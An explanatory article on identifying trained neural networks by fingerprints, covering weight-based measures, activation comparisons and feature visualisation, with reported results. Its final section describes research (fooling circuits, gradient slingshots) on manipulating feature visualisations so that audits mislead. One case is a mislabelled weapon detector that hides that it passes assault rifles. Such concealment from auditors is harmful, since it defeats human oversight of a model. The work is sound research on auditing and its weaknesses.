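# Identifying a neural network from its internal activations and feature visualisations

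## What a network fingerprint is and what can be read from inside a model

A neural network fingerprint is a set of measurements meant to distinguish one trained model, and any model derived from it, from all others. Investigators use it to compare a source model, whose origin they know, with a suspect model, which they have a copy of but whose origin they cannot confirm. They want to know whether the suspect was made by modifying the source or trained separately.

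People may need to identify a model's origin when it leaks, or when someone ignores the licence it was published under. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), describes a case of each. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model called Miqu to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. In the same year a team released a model called Llama3-V without saying that they had derived it from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. After public scrutiny they acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model. In both cases someone who knew the model's origin eventually confirmed it, but a fingerprint has to identify a model without that confirmation.

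### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two units in the middle and one output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Let the first unit have the weights 1 and 0, so that it passes on the first input, and let the second have 0 and 1, so that it passes on the second. The output unit has the weights 3 and 1: it adds three times the first unit's number to the second unit's. (Real units also put their sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic easy and makes no difference to what follows, as long as every unit in the middle uses the same function.)

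Units at the same depth form a layer. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and a layer's representation of that input is the vector of all its units' activations. For the input (1, 0), the middle layer's representation is also (1, 0), and the network outputs 3.

A model's weights are fixed once training ends, so an examiner can compare two models' weights without running either model. Activations depend on the input, so to compare them the examiner must first choose a set of inputs, called probe inputs, and give the same ones to both models. Both comparisons work the same way on real models, but they involve many numbers. Llama-2-7b, a language model used in many of this field's experiments, has about seven billion weights and represents each piece of text as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

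### Fingerprints, watermarks and access

An owner can also deliberately put a mark, called a watermark, into a model, for instance by training it to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. A fingerprint requires no change to the model. The difference matters most when a model is already in circulation, because it is then too late to add a watermark, as *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out.

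Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both techniques and call an ownership watermark an "invasive" fingerprint. In a later survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that the secret-prompt method is called a fingerprint in some papers and a watermark in others, and they reserve "fingerprint" for methods that don't modify the model. The standards body MPAI makes the same distinction in a 2026 specification, calling watermarking "active" tracing and fingerprinting "passive". The narrower usage seems better because the two techniques give different kinds of evidence. A watermark detector checks for a mark that the owner chose and holds the key to, whereas a fingerprint match is a similarity score, and conclusions drawn from it are "generally probabilistic rather than cryptographically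 guaranteed", as Liu and colleagues put it.

What an examiner can measure depends on their access to the model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines white-box access as access to the model's weights, architecture, intermediate representations and gradients, which give the effect of a small change in each weight. Anyone who downloaded Miqu had this access. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and see the outputs, like a customer using a rival's chatbot. Liu and colleagues add an intermediate grey-box case, in which the examiner can see a limited part of the model's internals.

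White-box methods have worked better than black-box methods. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which itself proposes a black-box method, attributes the gap to a model's outputs being more random and less stable than its weights. But *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* tested white-box methods designed for text-only models on models that also handle images, and found that the methods' ability to identify a model was substantially limited.

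### Robustness and uniqueness

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, say a fingerprint should be robust, so that it still matches after someone trains the model further or deletes some of its weights. It should also be unique, so that it doesn't match a model from elsewhere, even one with the same architecture.

Either property is easy to get without the other. Two different weight files practically never share a checksum, but a thief can change the checksum by altering a single weight out of seven billion. A test that returns "related" for every model will never miss a derived model, but it can't distinguish derived models from unrelated ones.

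Two models are related if one is a modified version of the other, or if both were made from the same trained weights. A test's true positive rate is the share of related pairs that it calls related, and its true negative rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it calls unrelated. A test that calls every pair related has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%.

That result has also occurred in practice. Tang and colleagues ran six fingerprinting methods on 56 language models from seven families. One was REEF, Zhang and colleagues' method, which compares two models' representations of the same texts. With a score of 0.5 or more counting as a match, REEF classed all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs as related. The fixed cut-off is part of the problem, because related pairs did score higher on average (0.889 against 0.728). *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues,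 2025) lists an extremely low false-positive rate among the conditions for a practical method, because a false positive is a false accusation of theft.

### What happens when two units change places

If we swap the two middle units of the small network, along with their outgoing weights, the first unit passes on the second input and the second unit passes on the first. The output weights become 1 and 3 instead of 3 and 1.

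| Input | Middle layer before | Middle layer after | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −3 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

The two copies give the same output on every input. But if an examiner compares each unit with the unit previously in its position, the activations differ by 1 on all four inputs. No activation in this layer exceeds 1, so this comparison makes two copies of the same network look unrelated.

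A reordering of this kind is called a permutation, and it leaves the network's function unchanged in a layer of any size. *VeFA* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning, shows this for a network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and nonlinear function σ. If P is a matrix that reorders the units and Pᵀ is the matrix that restores their original order, then W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x) for every input x. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which give the same function.

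Training starts from random weights, and which of these orders it settles on depends on that random start. There is no reason to expect unit 17 in one network to do the same work as unit 17 in a separately trained network, even if both contain a unit for that work somewhere. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, instead starts from the parent's weights and normally changes them only a little, so unit 17 of the copy is still recognisably unit 17 of the parent.

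If two models agree unit by unit in the original order, that is hard to explain except by common descent. Disagreement doesn't show that they are unrelated, because somebody may have shuffled the units to disguise a copy.

### Two yardsticks that use only the weights

Researchers usually test a new fingerprint against two older ones that don't require activations, both from *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

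Parameter cosine similarity, or PCS, is the plain version. Write all the weights of each model in one long row, θ_A and θ_B, and take the cosine of the angle between the two rows:

PCS = ⟨θ_A, θ_B⟩ / (‖θ_A‖ ‖θ_B‖)

The score is 1 if the rows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Zeng, Wang and colleagues' slides for *HuRef*, models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B, such as Alpaca and Vicuna, keep a high PCS with their parent, while separately trained models score almost zero. The researchers also tried to break the measure by fine-tuning LLaMA with a penalty that pushed its weights away from their original direction, but the model's performance deteriorated quickly as the similarity fell.

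Permuting a network's hidden units defeats a cosine comparison of weights, because it changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes. The small network's weights, listed in a row, are (1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1) before the swap and (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 3) after it. The cosine between the two is 6/12, or 0.5.

Invariant cosine similarity (ICS) avoids this problem by multiplying weights together before comparing them. For each input in the small network, we multiply the weights along each path to the output and add the products. The first input gives 1×3 + 0×1 = 3 and the second gives 0×3 + 1×1 = 1. After the swap, the sums are 0×1 + 1×3 = 3 and 1×1 + 0×3 = 1. Swapping the units only reorders the terms in each sum, so the totals stay the same and the cosine similarity between the two sets of totals is 1.

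HuRef does this for transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. A transformer looks up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a table X, then uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, to set how strongly each token's vector draws on the others. Zeng and colleagues take the product X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ. Anyone who permutes the columns of X must reorder the rows of both matrices to match, and each reordering cancels with its inverse in the product. Two further products treat the remaining attention matrices and the feed-forward layers in the same way. Tang and colleagues' version uses 4,096 rarely used tokens and the last two layers, which gives a 384 MiB fingerprint for a model of any size. The PCS fingerprint is the model's weights, which take up about 26,700 MiB for Llama-2-7b.

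(HuRef also turns these products into pictures of dogs, so that people can see at a glance which models share a parent. The pictures encode weights. They have nothing to do with the images that researchers synthesise to excite a network's units.)

On the 56 models of Tang and colleagues, PCS and ICS had the opposite fault to REEF. Neither misclassified any unrelated pair as related, but PCS identified only 91.7% of the related pairs that it could compare, and ICS 93.9%. Extensive retraining and changes to the shape of the weight matrices reduce their accuracy most, which is much of the reason for looking at activations.

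The published scores need some care, though, because a baseline's low score may result from how it was coded. For WizardMath-7b, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, Zhang and colleagues report a PCS of 0.0250 with the parent, while Tang and colleagues report 0.9996. A likely cause is that Tang and colleagues line up corresponding weights before comparing them, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe flattening all the weights and comparing them directly. With that method, one extra row in the token table would misalign every later weight. The ICS results also conflict. Permutation should leave ICS at 1, and it does in Tang and colleagues' tests, but Zhang and colleagues report 0.19 for a permuted Llama-2-7b.

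### What there is to read

Liu and colleagues sort language model fingerprints by where the evidence comes from. The threats in their scheme include distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an old one's outputs, and merging, which means combining several models into one.

| Kind of fingerprint | What the examiner measures | Access needed | What threatens the match |
|---|---|---|---|
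| Parameter-space | The weights, or quantities computed from them | White-box | Reordered weights, fine-tuning, distillation, merging |
| Representation-space | Activations or gradients on probe inputs | White-box or grey-box, occasionally black-box | Choice of probe inputs, fine-tuning, distillation, merging |
| Behavioural | Responses to chosen prompts | Black-box | Randomness in the replies, hidden instructions, refusal rules |

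PCS and ICS belong in the top row. Liu and colleagues judge that fingerprints in the middle row can withstand changes to the weights but may struggle to tell apart closely related models with similar architectures. Their scheme covers language models only, so it has no place for a technique from image recognition that also reads a network from within. With that added, an examiner who can see inside a model has five main things to work with:

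- **Synthesised images.** Feature visualisation starts from noise and adjusts an image until it strongly excites a chosen part of the network. Researchers developed it to understand networks, not to identify them.
- **Single neurons.** The examiner records one unit's activations over the probe inputs and looks for a unit in the other model that behaves alike, wherever it stands in the order.
- **Layer geometry.** In the small network the representations of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) lie 2 apart both before and after the swap. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), the score that REEF uses, compares how two layers arrange the same inputs and ignores the order of the units.
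- **Attention.** A transformer computes afresh, for each text, how strongly every token draws on the others. *AttnDiff* (2026) builds a fingerprint from how this pattern shifts between two prompts with conflicting meanings.
- **Change from layer to layer.** Tang and colleagues measure how far each layer moves a representation relative to its length, how that amount differs from the layer before, and how far the representation has travelled since the start. All three depend only on the lengths of vectors, which stay the same when the units change places.

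## How researchers turn a network's inner responses into images

Researchers developed feature visualisation to find out what the units in an image classifier respond to, and some later researchers built on it to replace missing training data. These methods need little besides the network itself, so an examiner with white-box access could use them on a suspect model, although neither group designed them to identify models.

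The idea of finding images that excite a particular unit comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from a cell in its visual cortex, and found that the cell fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. For a unit in a neural network, one could check which photographs in a large collection excite it most. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) list several drawbacks of this method in their survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. The collection may not contain the most exciting image. If a photograph of a bird on a branch excites the unit, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch caused the response. The model's training images may also be unavailable, as they usually are to someone examining a leaked model.

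### Following the gradient

In 2009 Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced activation maximisation, which builds the image instead of searching for it:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network and read the activation of the chosen unit.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on that activation of a small change in each pixel.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
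5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the activation is high enough.

If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the aim is to find

x* = arg max a(x)

and each round applies the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε ∂a(xₜ)/∂xₜ

where ε is the step size. Training a network uses the same calculus, but it adjusts the weights to suit the images. Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

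The small network from the previous section illustrates the procedure. Its output is three times the first input plus the second, so the gradient of the output is (3, 1). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the input moves to (0.3, 0.1) and then to (0.6, 0.2), and the output rises from 0 to 1 to 2. The output would rise forever if nothing limited the size of the input. In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the program has to recalculate it at every step, and the search may end at a local maximum that is not the highest one.

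### Choosing what to excite

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, worked out how to get clear pictures this way from GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, which means each layer applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image. A layer's activations therefore form a block, with two dimensions for position and a third for the detectors, which are called channels. What researchers choose to maximise determines what the picture shows.

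| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activation at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions |
| Layer | The squares of all the layer's activations |
| Class, before normalisation | The class's raw score, or logit |
| Class, after normalisation | The class's probability |

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures with the channel objective. DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for making psychedelic images, uses the layer objective.

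Optimising an image for a class's logit gives different results from optimising it for the class's probability. A classifier turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With two classes whose logits are both 2, each class has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 98%, although its own logit is unchanged. An image can therefore raise a class's probability by containing nothing that suggests the other classes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by optimising logits.

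Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. The target unit may not be the most active in its layer, so the image may not show what is particular to that unit. The researchers recommend maximising the logarithm of the probability instead, which also depends on the competing units and which they found easier to optimise than the probability itself.

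### Why the first pictures were noise, and what removed it

With no other constraint, the procedure rarely produces anything recognisable. The activation rises, but the image fills with fine, high-frequency patterns that never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say that they don't fully understand why. Layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones seem to be part of the cause. When the gradient is calculated backwards through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than others, in a checkerboard pattern. The resulting images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

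Researchers have mostly responded by subtracting a penalty R(x) from the activation or by restricting how the image can change. A frequency penalty increases with the image's total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly in each round has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, which are high-frequency too.

Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. This removes patterns that excite the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place, but keeps recognisable features such as an ear or an eye. Even small random movements were very effective.

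Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's own main contribution was to change how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program stores the strength of each wave (the image's Fourier form) instead of the colour of each pixel, and scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy. It also separates the colour channels, which are correlated in photographs. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, so after the scaling a step of a given size alters broad shapes much more than fine texture. This changes which direction increases the network's response most steeply, without moving the peaks of that response. The team could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks.

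Their full procedure took 2,560 steps in this space to make one picture. In each step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Anyone comparing pictures from two networks has to hold all of these settings constant.

The strongest constraint is a second network, a generator trained to turn short codes into realistic images. The program then adjusts the code instead of the pixels. In Nguyen and colleagues' version, the code has 4,096 numbers. This method produces the most lifelike pictures, but it may be impossible to tell which of their features came from the network under study and which from the generator.

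### One unit, several pictures

A single picture can also mislead about what a unit responds to. For one channel of GoogLeNet, the basic procedure gave an image with eyes and downward curves, which looked like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then made several pictures at once, adding a term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves, but they all had a fur-like texture. The photographs that most excited the channel were also consistent with a broader response to fur-like texture. One showed a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

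To measure the difference between pictures, they first record which channels are active together in each, ignoring position. For channels i and j this is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

summed over all positions x, y. The diversity term is minus the sum, over all pairs of pictures, of the cosine similarity between their G matrices. It has side effects, because the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details such as stray eyes.

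For another channel, the same method produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Because such a channel responds to more than one subject, someone comparing two networks by one picture per channel could see a cat from the first and a car from the second, even if the channels were identical.

### From single units to a whole photograph

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) wanted to show what GoogLeNet detects in a particular photograph and how those detections lead to its answer. At each position in a layer, the activations of all the channels form a vector. The team synthesised an image for each vector, giving the most weight to the channels most active at that position. They laid the images out in a grid matching the photograph, so for a photograph of a dog, an image of a floppy ear appeared roughly where the dog's ear was. They sized each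 image according to the length of its vector.

*Activation Grids*, a code notebook published with the article, makes a small picture for each position in the chosen layer. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, that layer has 14 by 14 positions, so the program makes 196 pictures. When it made them independently, neighbouring pictures could differ arbitrarily, with a dog's snout facing left in one and right in the next. The improved version builds each picture partly from its own parameters and partly from parameters shared with pictures for similar vectors. Each picture can still become any image, but similar vectors now tend to produce similar pictures.

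A grid of 196 pictures is still a lot to take in, and a layer has hundreds of channels. To summarise it, the team arranged the activations in a table A with one row per position and one column per channel, and approximated it as a product of two much smaller tables:

A ≈ S C

With six groups, S gives the strength of each group at each position, and C gives the share of each channel in each group. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows no negative entries, so groups can only add to the description and can't cancel each other. In the team's experience, this made the groups more independent and easier to interpret. The team then synthesises a picture for each group, and S shows where in the photograph that group is active.

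Each photograph needs its own factorisation, so these groups describe the image as much as they describe the network. A semantic dictionary, the article's name for a list that pairs each unit with its synthesised picture, is more reusable. But it depends on each unit having a fairly consistent meaning across images, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues acknowledge that many units lack one.

### DeepInversion: images that match a network's stored statistics

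In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) wanted to distil a network without any real images. Distillation trains a new network (the student) to match an old one (the teacher), and normally requires the teacher's training images or similar ones. Owners often can't share those images for reasons of privacy, size or competition, so Yin and colleagues set out to synthesise substitutes from the teacher.

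Their method, DeepInversion, starts from noise and a target class y, and adjusts the image x̂ to make this sum as small as possible:

L(x̂, y) + α₁ R_TV(x̂) + α₂ R_ℓ2(x̂) + α₃ R_feature(x̂)

L is the classification loss, which falls as the teacher gives class y a higher probability. The next two terms are the image prior. R_TV is the total variation penalty, and R_ℓ2 penalises extreme pixel values. The α's set the weight of each term.

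The last term is the new one, and it relies on batch normalisation, a component of most convolutional networks of that period. During training, a batch normalisation layer takes each channel's activations over the current batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The network also has to work later on single images, so the layer keeps a running average of the means and variances. Both averages remain in the model's file after training. If mₗ and vₗ are the stored means and variances for layer l, and μₗ(x̂) and σₗ²(x̂) are those of the synthetic batch, then

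R_feature(x̂) = Σ ‖μₗ(x̂) − mₗ‖ + Σ ‖σₗ²(x̂) − vₗ‖

summed over the layers. For a layer with one channel, a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 1, a batch of synthetic images with mean 5 and variance 9 would incur a penalty of 3 + 8 = 11. To reduce the penalty, the program has to change the images until they excite the channel about as much, and as variably, as the training images did.

A further version, Adaptive DeepInversion, also uses the student to generate the images. It adds the term 1 − JS(p_T, p_S) to the loss, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the teacher's and student's output probabilities differ. Minimising this term favours images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student doesn't yet, so each new batch covers something the student has missed.

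Yin and colleagues tested the terms on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added the terms one at a time and trained a new student on the resulting images after each addition. The figures are each student's accuracy on real photographs.

| Images made with | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student | VGG-11 teacher, VGG-11 student |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only (optimised noise) | 13.6% | 13.6% |
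| + image prior | 30.0% | 36.6% |
| + stored statistics | 91.4% | 84.2% |
| + student in the loop | 93.3% | 90.8% |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | *95.4%* | *92.3%* |

A student trained on optimised noise did little better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, even though the teacher assigned such images to the right classes. Most of the improvement came with the stored statistics, which added 61 percentage points for the ResNet pair. Because the experiment added the terms cumulatively, it doesn't show how well the statistics would work without the image prior.

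The method can also be used with networks that don't store these averages. For the VGG-11 pair, Yin and colleagues also estimated the means and variances by running real training images through the teacher. The student reached 84.4% accuracy with the stored values, 83.6% with estimates from 100 images, and 61.8% with estimates from a single image.

On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they tried three uses:

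- **Distillation.** A new ResNet-50 trained on 140,000 synthetic images reached 73.8% accuracy, against 77.3% for its teacher.
- **Pruning.** Removing a fifth of a ResNet-50's filters cut its accuracy from 76.1% to 16.6%. Retraining on images from the adaptive version brought it back to 73.3%, compared with 74.9% for retraining on 100,000 real ImageNet images.
- **Continual learning.** They added 200 bird species to a ResNet-18 and used synthetic images to stop it losing the old classes. Accuracy averaged over the old and new sets was 67.6%, against 69.1% with real images in their place. When the new classes were similar to the old ones, the method did no better than an earlier one that stored no images.

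Making 215,000 of these images at full ImageNet size took 2,800 hours on Nvidia V100 processors, or about 47 seconds per image. Starting at half the resolution and enlarging the image partway through cut this time by a factor of 10.7. At that rate, one processor can make a hundred images in roughly seven minutes, so computing time need not stop an examiner who wants a sample from each of two models.

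### Activation maximisation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the basic method. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies it, in Fourier form, to a network that analyses microscope images of patients' neurons. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimises an image to increase the predicted response of a face-selective area of the human brain. The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times as strong as the predicted response to a photograph of a face.

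Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as tokens, so they have no convolutional channels to excite. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) instead treated the values at one position in every token's vector as a channel. They generated images from a transformer and three convolutional networks using 1,000 optimisation steps in Fourier space. The transformer's images were more abstract and diffuse, and they report that optimisation gets harder as models grow.

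DeepInversion has a more basic problem with transformers. The usual designs normalise each token separately and store no running averages, so DeepInversion's most important term, which relies on those averages, can't be used. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, instead measure activations on real photographs, usually 50 of the target class. They sort each channel's activations and match the whole sorted list rather than just the mean and variance, because they found that activations often don't follow the bell curve those two numbers would describe.

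They also checked whether the network used to make a picture for a class would classify it as that class. For a ResNet-50, this happened with 21.3% of the Fourier method's pictures and 29.4% of those from MACO, a 2023 refinement that fixes the wave strengths to those of typical photographs. DeepInversion scored 100% and VITAL 99.9%. On a large transformer, VITAL scored 89.6% and MACO 24.9%. Raising a class's logit evidently doesn't ensure that it becomes the highest, as the hartebeest and impala example suggested.

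DeepInversion's results depend on how many images it makes together, because it matches statistics over a batch. Görgün and colleagues measured the distance between its images and real photographs on a standard scale where lower is better. The distance was 35.8 when it made 64 images at a time and 123.8 when it made one at a time.

Because single neurons often respond to a mixture of things, many researchers now train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations in terms of a larger set of features, few of them active at once. They then make pictures of these features instead of the neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for DINOv3, a recent image model, using a diffusion model to keep the pictures realistic. Human raters gave the pictures an average of 2.92 out of 4 for interpretability,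 compared with 1.92 for MACO at a similar level of activation.

Their paper also explains what is wrong with the older pictures. Maximising s(x) − λR(x), a feature's activation minus a weighted penalty, is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)). The penalty acts as a crude assumption about what images look like, so the picture reflects both the feature and the penalty. The most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution can also be very different from its typical samples.

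*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the real image patches that most excite each feature instead of synthesising images, because many early-layer features respond to only one or a few patches in a picture. Other methods rely more on a generator. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026), for example, alters an image's latent code to produce images that strongly activate artificial and biological units.

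### Why the statistics and the images looked like identity marks

The stored statistics are the simpler candidate because they are already in the file, and reading them requires no probe inputs and almost no computing. A ResNet-50 holds 53,120 of them, compared with 25 million weights. Yin and colleagues describe them as a history of the data the network has processed, recorded at several levels. Each one summarises how a particular channel responded to the training images, so it depends on the weights as well as the data. Two networks trained separately on the same photographs should therefore have different statistics.

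But the lists are easy to disturb. They follow the order of the channels, so permuting the channels scrambles them, although sorting each layer's values before comparing would fix this. Engineers also routinely merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring weights to make a model run faster, which removes the averages from the file. Judging by the VGG-11 experiment, the examiner could measure substitutes with about a hundred suitable images, but would then be comparing activations on chosen inputs rather than stored averages.

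Preferred images are less affected by a permutation. In the small network, the gradient of the output is (3, 1) whether or not the middle units are swapped. The middle units' gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), swap along with the units. Shuffling the units of a real network likewise reorders its preferred images without changing the set. The procedure also seems reasonably repeatable, since Nguyen and colleagues report that runs starting from different random images often converge to similar results.

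There is some evidence that the pictures reflect how a model was trained. Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs whose red, green and blue channels they had put in the wrong order. The mistake would have been hard to detect from the classifier's accuracy, but the synthesised pictures had the wrong colours. This helps show what data a model learned from, but it is less useful for identifying the model, because any other network trained on those photographs should produce the same colours.

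It is generally hard to tell networks apart by their class pictures because different networks produce similar ones. All four networks that Zhu and Cangelosi examined produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly", despite their different designs. The differences must lie in finer details, such as the repeated clusters in the smallest network's pictures and the sharply separated shapes in the ResNet's.

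Some of those details may come from the procedure. Yin and colleagues noticed that their images shared similar colours and backgrounds, and offered two explanations. The images might reveal the features that this particular classifier uses to tell classes apart, which is the information needed to identify a network. Or they might look alike because they all started from the same kind of noise. Yin and colleagues had also seen the style change with the optimisation settings. Nguyen and colleagues note that networks of different depths often need different settings to give good results, and that an image prior may suit one network better than another, which also makes it harder to compare models by their images.

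Realistic pictures could make this worse. A diffusion model makes every picture look more like an ordinary photograph, and Zhou and colleagues concede that it may hide evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural. That loss is often acceptable when the aim is to understand a feature, but the odd textures that these methods remove may be the most distinctive part of the picture for an examiner.

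Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues suggested comparing models as future work, and asked whether one could find the most analogous neurons in two completely different networks. To use the images as a fingerprint, an examiner would need to know how much they differ between two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The same program would have to make both sets of images with the same settings.

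## Can synthesised images tell one network from another?

Feature visualisations are not a reliable fingerprint, because a copied network may produce different images from the original and an unrelated network may produce similar ones. Other networks also recognise the more realistic images, and whoever controls a model can change its visualisations with little effect on its ordinary behaviour. Researchers have identified networks using synthesised inputs, but mostly by comparing how networks respond to the images rather than comparing the images themselves.

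### Images from one network, classified by others

Yin and colleagues ran a test to show that their images would be useful for other networks, but it also bears on uniqueness. They synthesised images from a ResNet-50, gave them to four other ImageNet classifiers, and counted how often each chose the intended class. They did the same with DeepDream images, made with the classification loss and the image prior but without the stored statistics.

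| Network classifying the images | DeepInversion images | DeepDream images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the source) | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 28.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 92.7% | 27.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 90.9% | 13.9% |
| VGG-11 | 80.1% | 6.7% |

Suppose an examiner tested an unknown network on a hundred of these images. With DeepDream images, the source network would classify all of them correctly and a ResNet-18 about 28. With DeepInversion images, the ResNet-18 would classify about 94 correctly, and a slightly damaged copy of the source could easily score that low.

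DeepInversion images contain shapes and textures that belong to the class, so any competent classifier recognises them. DeepDream images depend more on the peculiarities of the ResNet-50. More natural-looking images seem to reveal less about the network that produced them. Two kinds of image are weak evidence for a general rule, but experiments described below suggest the same pattern.

A class label is a coarse measurement, though. Five networks could all label a picture "volcano" even if only one of them could have produced its texture. To find such traces, an examiner would have to compare the pictures directly. Even with the same image prior and settings, the examiner would need to measure how much pictures from the same network differ when they start from different noise. Only larger differences could help to identify a network.

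### Changing the pictures and keeping the behaviour

A fingerprint also has to work when someone wants to hide a model's origin. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built networks whose feature visualisations were unrelated to what their units normally respond to. This was possible because a feature visualisation starts as noise and never closely resembles a photograph, so a network can learn to tell the two apart.

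The team added a small group of units, which they call a fooling circuit, to Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The circuit passes on the original unit's activation when the input is a photograph, but something else when it is a synthetic image. Visualising a unit that responds to photographs of feathers can then produce a picture of a doughnut.

Adding a circuit for every unit in the last layer could give each class the picture belonging to a different class, or make the units show an arbitrary image such as the Mona Lisa. Changing all the last layer's pictures reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Accuracy fell because the circuit occasionally misclassified one kind of input as the other.

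Their other method uses the fact that optimised images usually excite a unit much more strongly than photographs do. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive on photographs and respond only to such extreme inputs. Optimising an image for each of the 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture every time, and the network's accuracy did not change.

Both methods add parts to the network, which an examiner with white-box access could notice. In 2025 Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues showed in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* that fine-tuning can achieve a similar result without changing the architecture. Their training objective reshapes a unit's response to the unnatural inputs that the search passes through, so that the search ends at a chosen picture. It also keeps the layer's activations on real photographs close to their original values.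 The attacker needs to know roughly what kind of noise the examiner will start the search from.

The researchers tried this on the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50, with a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball as the target. The new picture had the dog's eyes and fur pattern and the ball's green colour, but not the photograph's full composition. Its similarity to the target, as measured by the image model CLIP, rose from 0.53 to 0.69, while the network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%. The unit still distinguished wolf spiders from everything else as well as before. At a similarity of 0.72, the network's accuracy was down to 71.5%. When the researchers gave almost all the weight to changing the picture, they ruined the network and the picture no longer resembled the target.

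Larger networks were easier to manipulate. Among 16 networks of different sizes trained on CIFAR-10, the smallest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the four widest lost between 2 and 5. Such a disguise would therefore probably reduce accuracy least in the large models that people have most reason to steal.

Bareeva and colleagues also staged an audit of a weapon detector. They trained the detector on mislabelled data so that it classed assault rifles as harmless, then changed the picture for its "assault rifle" feature to a gentoo penguin. The detector still classed every assault rifle as harmless, and its accuracy on other weapons fell only from 99.3% to 98.0%. An auditor who relied on the pictures would have had no reason to suspect the feature.

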